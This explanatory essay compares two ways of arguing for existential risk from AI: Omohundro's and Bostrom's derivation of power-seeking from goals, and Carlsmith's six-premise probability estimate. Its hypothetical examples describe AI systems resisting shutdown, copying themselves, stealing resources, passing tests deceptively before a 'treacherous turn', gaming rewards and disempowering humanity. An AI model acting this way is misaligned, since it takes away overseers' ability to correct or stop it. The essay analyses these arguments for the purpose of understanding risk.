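# From derived power-seeking to multiplied credences: two ways of arguing for existential risk from AI

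## Deductive arguments, default claims and multiplied probabilities

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or comparably permanent damage to humanity's future. People have argued for this risk in two different ways. Writers in the late 2000s and early 2010s reasoned that a machine with goals will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. On this view, danger follows, or very nearly follows, from what a capable agent is. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later treated power-seeking as uncertain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the path to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070.

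Someone who rejects the older argument has to find a faulty step in it, whereas it is possible to reject Carlsmith's figure while accepting every step as possible, by judging the probabilities too high or too low.

### The basic terms

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps achieve other goals. If Anna wants to see her brother get married in New York, being at the wedding is her final goal. Buying a plane ticket and getting up early to pack are instrumental goals, which she would drop if the wedding moved to her own town.

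Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a "drive" to do it, but most people, with very different final goals, have a reason to, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with those goals.

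In this literature, power means roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money, for example, can buy Anna a flight and her neighbour a piano. Carlsmith points out that power is therefore useful almost by definition. It does not follow that a particular machine will recognise that power is useful and act on it.

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. If Anna thinks there is a 30% chance that her flight will leave late, her credence in a late departure is 0.3. A friend who has seen the weather forecast may have a different credence in the same event.

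An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be closer to a student losing a year to illness than to a student dying, because the student who falls ill can still have most of the life she was going to have.

### Three strengths of argument

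If the premises of a valid deduction are all true, its conclusion must be true too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives this example: if it rains tomorrow, I will get wet; it will rain tomorrow; therefore, I will get wet. The argument is valid even if the forecast is doubtful, because validity concerns the link between premises and conclusion. We need other reasons to believe the premises.

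A default claim is a generalization about what to expect unless something specific intervenes. "Birds fly" is the usual example. If you heard that there was a bird in the next room, you would expect it to be able to fly, and if you then heard that it was a penguin, you would change your mind without having made any error of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls this kind of reasoning "defeasible", meaning that it can be rationally compelling without being deductively valid. Extra information can easily spoil a default inference, but it never spoils a valid deduction, because the old premises still guarantee the conclusion.

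A probabilistic estimate attaches a credence to the conclusion. Like a default claim, it allows for the conclusion to be false, but it also gives the probability of that.

The same argument can take any of these forms. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, offers a convenient one about a chess-playing machine: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess once someone turns you off, then you should try to stay on. As a deduction it might run:

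1. The machine tries to do whatever best serves its goal of playing good chess.
2. Keeping people from switching it off would best serve that goal.
3. So the machine tries to keep people from switching it off.

The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on line 1, which is a very strong assumption. A real chess program may consider only moves on the board, in which case it has no plan about its off switch. Omohundro's own sentence ends in a "should", so it describes what would serve the goal. Predicting from this what the machine will do requires something like line 1. Line 2 can also fail, since Omohundro allows for "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off, though he thinks them irrelevant to most real systems.

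As a default claim, the argument is that a machine with the goal of playing good chess will try to keep people from switching it off unless something specific intervenes. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses similar wording, defining "drives" as tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted". Two kinds of evidence could change this conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock called them rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A log showing that operators had shut the machine down a hundred times without resistance would be a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. The discovery that the machine plans only over board positions would be an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the usual connection between having the goal and trying to prevent shutdown.

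As a probabilistic estimate, the argument might be that there is a 25% chance (an invented number) that within the next year this machine, in this laboratory, will try to keep people from switching it off. This version needs details that the others don't, such as which machine and by what date.

A claim can hold by default without being probable. The encyclopedia's entry on defeasible reasoning notes that "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird unable to fly. Accounts of default reasoning differ on whether the conclusion has to hold in nearly all the cases where the premises do, or in the most normal of those cases. So two people can agree that machines with goals seek power by default and still disagree widely about how likely any actual machine is to do so, for instance because only one of them expects engineers to intervene.

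Deduction and probability also work together, since people can be unsure of the premises of a valid argument. It is a theorem that the uncertainty of the conclusion (one minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. With 90% credence in each of lines 1 and 2 above, credence in the conclusion should therefore be at least 80%. Each further uncertain premise lowers this minimum, and with ten premises at 90% each it reaches zero.

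### Multiplying conditional credences

When an outcome requires several things to happen, the chain rule of probability gives the chance that they all do. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose Anna is flying to New York for a wedding that evening and has to change planes. She worries that her first flight will leave late (A), that she will miss her connection (B), and that no later flight would get her there in time (C). She puts the chance of a late departure at 30%, the chance of missing the connection if the first flight leaves late at 50%, and the chance that no later flight would arrive in time if both happen at 40%. This puts the chance of all three at 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%.

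If Anna took a thousand such trips, the first flight would leave late on 300 of them. She would miss her connection on 150 of those, and be stranded on 60 of those 150. The 50% applies only to trips with a late departure, and the 40% only to trips where she has also missed her connection. Every factor after the first must therefore be a conditional credence, which is a credence in one claim on the supposition that certain others are true.

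Using unconditional probabilities can cause a large error. Suppose Anna also misses her connection on 2% of the trips that start on time, so that her overall chance of missing it is 16.4%. Suppose too that the chance that no later flight would do is 10% on a random day but 40% after a late departure and a missed connection, because bad weather tends to cause all these problems at once. Multiplying 30%, 16.4% and 10% gives about 0.5%, a twelfth of the correct answer.

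The error made the estimate too low here because each misfortune made the next more likely, but it can also make an estimate too high. If airlines always held connecting flights for late passengers, a late departure would raise the chance of missing the connection by less, and might even lower it. A forecaster therefore has to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened and then estimate the probability of the next one afresh. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of doing this among the possible biases in his own method, and it is part of what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky means when he warns of a "multiple-stage fallacy".

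### Why the product is a lower bound

Anna's 6% is her credence in missing the wedding through that particular run of bad luck. She could also fall ill, or go to the wrong church. If she misses the wedding for some such reason on 3% of the 940 trips where the three-step disaster does not occur, that adds about 28 trips to the original 60, and her total chance of missing it comes to about 8.8%. The product of the steps' probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the probability of the outcome, and equals it only if the outcome can't happen any other way.

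Carlsmith says the same of his own estimate. Developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that one of his premises describes. They might accidentally release a system that nobody found attractive to release. Systems outside his definition of the dangerous type might also seek power. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for cases like these. He leaves out catastrophes that do not centre on AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions, such as AI putting power in the hands of the wrong people.

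"Lower bound" here means only that anyone who holds these credences in the steps must, to be consistent, hold a credence in the outcome at least as high as their product. If the credences in the steps are too high, the true risk may be well below that product.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive estimates

A conjunctive estimate multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all happen, so it cannot be higher than the probability of the least likely step. A disjunctive estimate is for an outcome that any one of several routes would bring about, so it cannot be lower than the probability of the most likely route. If three independent conditions each have a probability of 50%, the chance that all three hold is 12.5%, and the chance that at least one holds is 87.5%.

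*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, uses Carlsmith's model as its example of a conjunctive model. Its disjunctive example comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who holds that any of several conditions could lead to catastrophe. The entry treats both as simplifications, since a disaster might occur if A and B are both true, or if C alone is true. Anna's 8.8% has this mixed form because it combines the product of three steps with everything else that might keep her from the wedding.

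Any conjunctive estimate of failure is also a disjunctive estimate of success. Leaving illness and wrong churches aside, Anna gets to the wedding if her first flight leaves on time (70%), if it leaves late but she still makes her connection (15%), or if she misses the connection but finds a later flight (9%). These add up to 94%, which agrees with the 6% chance that she misses the wedding. In an appendix, Carlsmith reframed his own argument this way, counting the failure of any one premise as a way of avoiding the catastrophe, and arrived at about a 95% chance of avoiding it. Consistent credences give the same result under either framing, but people's actual answers may not, and Carlsmith did the exercise partly to check for this. On a disjunctive model of catastrophe like Soares's, survival requires several things to go right together.

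### From Omohundro to the reviews of Carlsmith

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, posted his paper on AI drives in November 2007, and it appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He presented it at the University of Memphis that March and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). In 2012 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, named the instrumental convergence thesis and paired it with the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew a stronger conclusion, which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes in a paper testing it: "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Carlsmith's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy followed in April 2021. Open Philanthropy had asked outside readers to review the draft, and Carlsmith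 (2021) published their comments and probabilities that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his own estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. By October 2023 the collection had grown to cover ten named reviewers, two anonymous ones and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events.

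## The view that power-seeking follows from having goals

Omohundro begins his 2008 talk by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He thinks the same pressures act on all such systems, whatever their goals and whether they run on neural networks, theorem provers or something else. His main example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He concludes that unless someone designs it very carefully, this robot will resist attempts to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal.

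### Omohundro's derivation

A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. A better way of choosing moves would help the chess robot in every later game, not just one, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself. But a botched change that altered its goal would also affect every later game, so Omohundro expects the robot to study its own workings before it changes them.

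Next, the robot needs to be clear about its goal, because its future versions will make their own changes. This gets harder if its designers also want it to play checkers, since it then has to weigh one game against the other. Economists represent such trade-offs with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is. According to a theorem from economics, as Omohundro states it, an agent must act as if it were maximizing its expected utility (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) or be open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own standards.

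Competition in markets and in nature penalizes only the kinds of irrationality that rivals currently exploit. Omohundro thinks a system that can inspect its own design would also remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and so come close to the economist's ideal of a rational agent. Bostrom is less sure. He points out that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it refuses to bet or never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit those beliefs, and it avoids some of the thinking needed to make them coherent.

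Once the system has a utility function, it has a reason to protect that function from change. If an arsonist could talk a book-loving agent into wanting to burn books, the agent's future actions would work against what it now values. Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system might change its utility function if the function refers to its own contents, if the function takes up so much storage that deleting part of it is worthwhile, or if adding a taste for revenge would deter attackers. He considers the first two unlikely in practice.

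Omohundro argues that self-protection follows in the same way, because a robot that has been switched off can't play chess. Finally, the robot would seek resources. Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, and the chess robot could also use money to buy books and hire tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people to get these resources.

In his abstract, Omohundro says the drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", though he says only that "almost all" systems will protect their utility functions.

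### What "unless explicitly counteracted" allows

An example with invented numbers shows how the exception works. Suppose the operators plan to switch the chess robot off at midnight. If it spends the evening playing, it will win about ten more games. If it instead tries to copy itself onto another computer, it has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the copy would then win 100,000 games. Trying to copy itself therefore yields 1,000 wins on average, so a robot that maximizes its expected number of wins will try to escape, even though nobody programmed it to value survival.

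Now suppose its designers make any escape attempt count as the loss of 5,000 games. An attempt is then worth minus 4,000 games on average, so the robot plays chess until midnight. The designers have explicitly counteracted the drive by changing the robot's goal.

Omohundro thinks locking the robot in would not achieve the same result. In the talk, he says that a system kept away from its own code would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. He also doubts that every change to the goal would work. A system with a built-in revulsion to rewriting itself might build a second system to do the rewriting. Similarly, a chess robot penalized for escaping might persuade a person to make the copy. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) recommends putting "prosocial terms" into the utility functions of such systems, backed by laws and enforcement like those that restrain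 human sociopaths.

The argument is therefore a near-entailment, in which very weak assumptions are supposed to imply that a machine with goals will seek power unless someone deliberately prevents it. On this view, a machine can be made safe, but most of the obvious ways of doing so fail.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom gave the argument a more careful form in 2012 with his instrumental convergence thesis. He claimed that we can identify several instrumental values that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that, as a result, these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

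The second half follows from the first only if agents notice what would help them achieve their goals and then act on it. Bostrom expects this because he thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons. He therefore concentrates on superintelligent agents, meaning agents that reason about means and ends far better than any human.

The word "many" can also describe a small share of a large group. Many people play the violin, but you wouldn't expect the next person you meet to play it. Bostrom makes a stronger claim when he introduces the thesis, where he describes goals that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue.

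He discusses five of these instrumental values: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Each has exceptions. For example, an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much intelligence itself, and an agent might change its final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Extra resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent without cheap technology, and rivals may already have taken them.

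Bostrom's strongest claims are about a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. Such an agent could build one self-replicating probe whose copies could colonize much of the observable universe, so acquiring each additional resource would take it very little effort. Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one that only wants to make 32 paperclips. It could then use more resources to count them again and again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if getting resources took no effort and the agent had nothing better to do, it would have no reason to stop.

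Bostrom paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which is that intelligence and final goals can in principle vary more or less independently. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he doesn't mind the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. This man could be a brilliant planner, though we might call him irrational. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would act on, a superintelligent machine might ignore them.

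This thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. Bostrom himself says it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. He also claims that a machine that values only calculating the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That claim matters a good deal for how worried we should be, but he does little to defend it in the 2012 paper.

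### How catastrophe becomes the default outcome

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined the two theses with a claim about the advantage of being first. He did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to let it shape the future of life from Earth.
2. It could easily have final goals quite unlike human ones.
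3. It would likely have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit.
4. Human beings consist of useful resources, such as conveniently located atoms, and need many other resources to survive.
5. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that would lead to human extinction.
6. So the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe.

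Step 5 is a reasonable conclusion from the first four because it only concerns what could happen. Step 6 is a much stronger claim. Suppose you leave a sandwich on the kitchen table. The dog may be in the kitchen, it could easily be hungry, and a hungry dog would likely eat the sandwich. You have good reason to worry, but to expect the dog to eat the sandwich, you would need to think that it is normally in the kitchen and normally hungry.

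Bostrom is cautious here too, saying that we can begin to see "the outlines of an argument for fearing" that catastrophe is the default. Other people's versions can sound more deductive. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's main argument, Betz also concludes only that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", but he starts from stronger premises. One is that a superintelligence has the means to control any resources on Earth. Another is that all superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many resources as possible "no matter what their final goals", whereas Bostrom's thesis covers only a wide range of goals.

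There are two obvious reasons to doubt step 6. Developers would presumably test a machine before releasing it, and they would try to give it good goals.

Bostrom's answer to the first is what he calls the treacherous turn. A machine with bad goals would do better to behave well while it was weak, so that people would let it out, and to act on those goals only once nobody could stop it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, adds that a machine might malfunction in a way that taught its programmers a false lesson, then let them shut it down, if it expected them to give its successor similar goals.

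This weakens the evidence from testing. Suppose you think a new machine is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and that a safe one would certainly pass your tests. If a dangerous one would pass only 20% of the time, a pass should raise your credence that the machine is safe from 50% to 83%. If a dangerous one is clever enough to pass 95% of the time, a pass should raise it only to 51%.

The treacherous turn therefore weakens one reason for thinking a machine safe, and only if the machine can plan beyond the test. It gives no reason by itself to think the machine dangerous. Someone convinced that all dangerous machines would behave well could watch good behaviour for decades without becoming any less worried. If they were wrong, they would need other evidence to discover it, such as a reliable way of reading a machine's goals from its internal workings.

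Bostrom worries that a machine could fulfil a goal that sounds good in a way that nobody intended. He imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and makes money. When it becomes clever enough, it realizes that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. The example shows that such a goal can be disastrous, but not how often developers would make this kind of mistake or whether they would notice it in time.

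### What the derivation assumes

Part of the argument really is deductive. If an agent always does whatever best serves its goal, and gaining power would best serve its goal, then it will try to gain power. For the second condition to hold, and for the agent to see that it does, several other things have to be true:

- The agent has a goal that extends into the future. If the chess robot cared only about tonight's games, it would gain nothing by surviving past midnight.
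- Unlike a program that looks only at the chessboard, it considers a wide range of actions, including ones its designers never thought of, and can tell roughly where they lead.
- More power keeps helping, either because the goal has no natural limit or because there is always something left to check.
- Gaining power is worth the cost. This depends on what rivals and human beings could do in response, and on whether the agent could get what it needs by trading.
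- Nothing else that the agent values outweighs the gain.

If all of these hold, there is little left to dispute about power-seeking, but an argument for extinction needs somewhat more. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that convergence on some instrumental goals isn't enough and that the convergence must be "catastrophic". Most people file tax returns, for example, and this convergence harms no one.

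Omohundro and Bostrom expect capable machines to meet these conditions unless someone intervenes, though they do not claim that every possible machine does. This expectation makes the argument a claim about what happens by default. Critics mainly dispute whether the conditions are as weak as they look, including in later attempts to prove formal theorems about power-seeking.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

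Yudkowsky and Soares defend the most confident current version of the view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, they hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth "will die". They mean this literally and don't qualify it with "probably".

But the claim is conditional. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the book's main concern as what would happen if engineers succeeded in building superintelligence, though the book also gives reasons to expect they will. Someone could accept the book's thesis and still think extinction unlikely if they expected governments to stop companies from trying to build superintelligence.

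Yudkowsky and Soares derive part of their argument from the nature of goals, and that part is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom said. *Instrumental Convergence*, one of the book's online supplements, points out that drivers have many different destinations but almost all of them need to stop for fuel. A superintelligence with strange goals would have reasons to survive, to take resources and to prefer plans with fewer chances of going wrong, even if it didn't hate us. It would also have a reason to keep people from building a second superintelligence, which might compete with it. An AI facing that risk might have to act quickly, whereas the chess robot could wait for a good moment.

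They say that such strategies help with "almost any goal", and they stress the "almost" because they accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about humans. They base their claim that we won't get one like that on how companies train AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares first claim that training produces systems with goals, whereas Omohundro had put goals into his definition. They argue that training rewards success, and that a system which keeps steering toward an outcome succeeds more often, so training tends to produce systems that behave as if they want things. They write that "wanting" is "an effective strategy for doing". Mowshowitz mentions a hacking exercise in which OpenAI's model o1 found that the server it was supposed to attack had not started, and worked out how to start it in a way that revealed the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but weaker evidence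 that the model had any goal that would outlast the task.

Their second claim is that the goals will be the wrong ones. In another of the book's online supplements, on why training may not give an AI the goals its trainers intended, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements, or approving looks from its owner. Any of these would lead it to paint the barn, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the AI was much smarter and had other options. Unlike the treacherous turn, this needs no deception, because even if the AI were sincere about the barn, its trainers would not know what it would do next.

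Training an AI to predict has less of this problem, according to *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. Two systems that are very good at predicting what a webcam will show next will make similar predictions, because what it will show has one right answer, but two systems can be very good at steering the world and may still steer it toward different outcomes.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to reproduce, but when sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of children, most people weren't interested. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran a light-hearted online poll offering to put one of the respondent's chromosomes into a million babies for $1, with the parents' consent. Almost half of more than 1,500 respondents said no, though this is genetically like having about 21,739 children. Yudkowsky and Soares warn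 against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing". In any case, natural selection had no plan and could not examine what it was producing, whereas AI developers can at least try to notice unwanted motives and train again.

The book concludes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however anyone trains it. The barn example shows that many different motives would fit the same good behaviour, but this isn't enough to support that conclusion. Some of those motives may be much more likely than others, and training might favour ones we would be happy with. The conclusion also requires the assumption that training has little power to select the few goals that would leave room for us.

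If we believe that, it is easier to see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident. They admit that they can't predict when superintelligence will arrive, what it will want or how it would defeat us. But they think nearly every answer leads to human extinction, so not knowing the answers doesn't make them doubt the outcome. In the same way, you can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat you. They also think we would have to succeed on the first real attempt, as with a space probe that nobody can repair after launch, because a failure would leave no one to try again.

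Mowshowitz agrees with most of this but would add "probably" before "dies". He says a reader could most reasonably object to three assumptions in the book's story of how an AI might take over: that copies of the AI work together, that it gets well ahead of other AIs, and that people fail to coordinate a response. He doesn't think the danger depends on this story, since he expects competition between several superintelligences to turn out badly for us too.

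## Carlsmith's six premises and the credences given to them

Carlsmith shares much of the older view. He thinks intelligent agents are a powerful force for changing the world, and that building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". But he wanted to spell out every step from there to a catastrophe without relying on the idea that advanced AI will maximize a utility function, which much of Omohundro's derivation depends on.

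Carlsmith's argument also requires fewer dramatic events than Bostrom's, which begins with one superintelligence gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a single system will dominate the world, that an AI will repeatedly improve itself, or that progress will suddenly speed up. Many AI systems with different aims could together leave people powerless. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have little say in what happens to them even though no single human rules the world.

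Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. A later deadline would raise his estimate. In the post that introduced his draft, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he describes the draft's views as "rough, unstable" and as his own, not Open Philanthropy's. He gave numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" can mean 1% to one reader and 30% to another, and they may never find out that they disagree.

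### APS systems

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems. The letters stand for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It doesn't have to be good at everything, so this is a much lower bar than superintelligence. Carlsmith accepts that some systems above the bar may be too weak to threaten anyone.

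Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Unlike a thermostat, the program AlphaGo does this. It beat the best human players of the board game Go by using a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request would qualify only if it chose what to write to further its own objectives.

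A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings. Such a system could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answer in its plans. AlphaGo can't do this, because its model covers only the Go board.

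The definition also allows an APS system's goals to be short-term and to change from one situation to another. The system may even consist of simpler systems, none of which qualifies alone. Carlsmith imagines a company that combines four programs into a system whose goal is to make the company rich, though none of the programs has that goal individually. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third checks whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth hands out the work.

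### Practical PS-alignment

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if the designers didn't intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An employee stealing money is like misalignment in this sense, but an employee giving a bad presentation is not.

Carlsmith concentrates on misaligned power-seeking, which he shortens to "PS", because not all misalignment threatens humanity. For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid might cut off a town during storms because of a flaw in its objectives. This could do serious harm, but the AI wouldn't be trying to take over more computers or resist the engineers who come to fix it.

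A system is fully PS-aligned if it wouldn't seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input, and practically PS-aligned if it doesn't do so on any input it will actually receive. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with Bob, a contractor who cares about money for himself and might empty the company's bank account if he had access and expected to get away with it. The company pays him for his work, keeps the account details secret, and can call the police. Bob therefore does his job, which makes him practically but not fully aligned. If he became a brilliant hacker, the same precautions might stop working.

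Safety depends on practical PS-alignment, which is easier for engineers to achieve because they can limit a system's capabilities and the situations it encounters, as well as its objectives. It is also harder to forecast, since all three affect the result.

### The premises

In simplified wording, Carlsmith's argument is that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (feasibility, 65%).
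2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (incentives, 80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than to build ones that wouldn't be but still look attractive to deploy (alignment difficulty, 40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (high-impact failures, 65%).
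5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (disempowerment, 40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (catastrophe, 95%).

Every credence after the 65% for feasibility assumes that the earlier premises are true.

For feasibility, Carlsmith relied on other people's forecasts as well as his own judgment. A model by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. It gives a probability above 65% that AI will transform the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by 2070. In April 2021, users on the forecasting site Metaculus put 54% on machines matching human intelligence by 2040. Experts' answers were harder to interpret. Depending on the wording of the question, they gave a chance of over 30% or over 50% that machines would be able to do every task better and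 more cheaply than people by 2066, but only 3% or 10% that all labour would be automated by then. Carlsmith didn't put much weight on those figures. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought anything under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people want tables and the cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if everyone would prefer fireproof ones. His main reason for the 80% is that planning and strategic awareness seem very useful for things people want done, such as running a company or designing experiments. Training might also produce these abilities whether or not developers wanted them. The other 20% is mostly for the possibility that specialized tools can do this work. He is wary of assuming that machines need an ability because people use it, since such predictions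 have a poor record. For example, people might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of their surroundings, but the cars of 2021 had little.

Alignment difficulty is the most complicated premise. Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very hard, partly because developers often have to reward something that only roughly matches what they want. When researchers rewarded an AI in a boat race for hitting green blocks, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. Even a perfect reward might not produce the right goal, as in the example of the AI trained to paint a barn. Developers might not understand a system cleverer than they are, and it might mislead them on purpose. Carlsmith also expects that a planner with bad objectives will seek power by default, though he treats this as an empirical claim.

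Even so, he gives the premise only 40%. Practical alignment might not be so hard if developers penalized every visible attempt to gain power and controlled what their systems could do. The premise also requires dangerous systems to look attractive, but testing should expose many of them. A system could pass by pretending to be safe, but it would have to care about what happens after deployment and fool people who were watching for this.

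The $1 trillion in the premise on high-impact failures is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Once tempting but dangerous systems exist, Carlsmith thinks, some company or government will probably use one, putting pressure on its competitors to do the same. He compares this with a laboratory that has bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gives them food and entertainment, but they would seize power given a good enough chance. It would be difficult to leave them in their cages during a pandemic. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that the premise is false because he expects smaller failures to come first and give people time to respond. The systems might also have limited abilities or short-term goals, and almost everyone has a reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

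That much damage would still fall far short of ending human control. To end it, AI systems might need money, computing power, factories or human helpers, some of which are hard to get in secret. A chip factory, for example, costs billions of dollars. Governments might also respond to a frightening accident with a ban. Countries have mostly avoided human cloning, and some cut back on nuclear power after accidents. But a world that had already failed to prevent so much damage might also fail to prevent more, especially if safe systems were more expensive or less capable than dangerous ones. Carlsmith puts disempowerment at 40%.

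Carlsmith hadn't thought much about the catastrophe premise, but he considered it very likely that if humanity permanently lost control without choosing to, it would lose most of its future's potential. You might disagree if you thought all very intelligent beings come to want the same good things. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith doubts this. He thinks sharing power with AI might one day be right, but he wants people to make that choice deliberately.

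### From 5% to more than 10%

The six credences multiply to 5.1%. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, APS systems would be feasible in 650, and there would be strong incentives to build them in 520 of those. Alignment would be difficult in 208 of the 520, and 135 of the 208 would have trillion-dollar failures. Humanity would lose control in 54 of those, and 51 of the 54 would end in existential catastrophe. The two 40% credences, for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, lower the product the most. If both were 100%, the product would be 32%.

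When Carlsmith tried lower and higher credences that he found defensible, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Lowering all six of his credences by about a quarter is enough to reduce the product to 1%, and raising them to 90%, 95%, 75%, 85%, 75% and 98% increases it to 40%. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. So the difference between his 5% and somebody else's 3% or 8% means little.

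In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith put his overall estimate above 10% but didn't say which premises he had changed his mind about. Modest changes would be enough, such as raising his credences in alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 57% each.

Carlsmith later shortened the report for *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection about whether improving the very long-term future should be a moral priority. Carlsmith (2023) announced the new version in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The new version is less than half as long as the original, and its conclusion compares what AI developers are doing to building "a second advanced species". One of the book's editors, the philosopher David Thorstad, had reviewed the original report and given a lower estimate than any other reviewer.

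### Carlsmith's cautions

Carlsmith worries that his method could mislead him. A forecaster who doesn't fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true will treat the premises as less closely connected than they are, as in the example of Anna's flights.

The result may also depend on how many premises there are. If you are reluctant to give any premise more than 80%, the product can be at most 26% with six premises and at most 11% with ten, whatever the argument is about. The product is also only a lower bound on the risk.

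These are all reasons to think that the product might be too low, but a bias in this method doesn't show that another method is better. Carlsmith answers that a short argument can hide the steps. If you ask someone directly whether AI will take over by 2070, they may not notice how many separate things would have to happen first. In reply to a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that he doesn't see giving up on splitting claims into parts as a solution.

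Carlsmith has other doubts that suggest the figure might be too high. The whole story strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong. Most of the people he talks to about AI are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers, though he admits this is hard.

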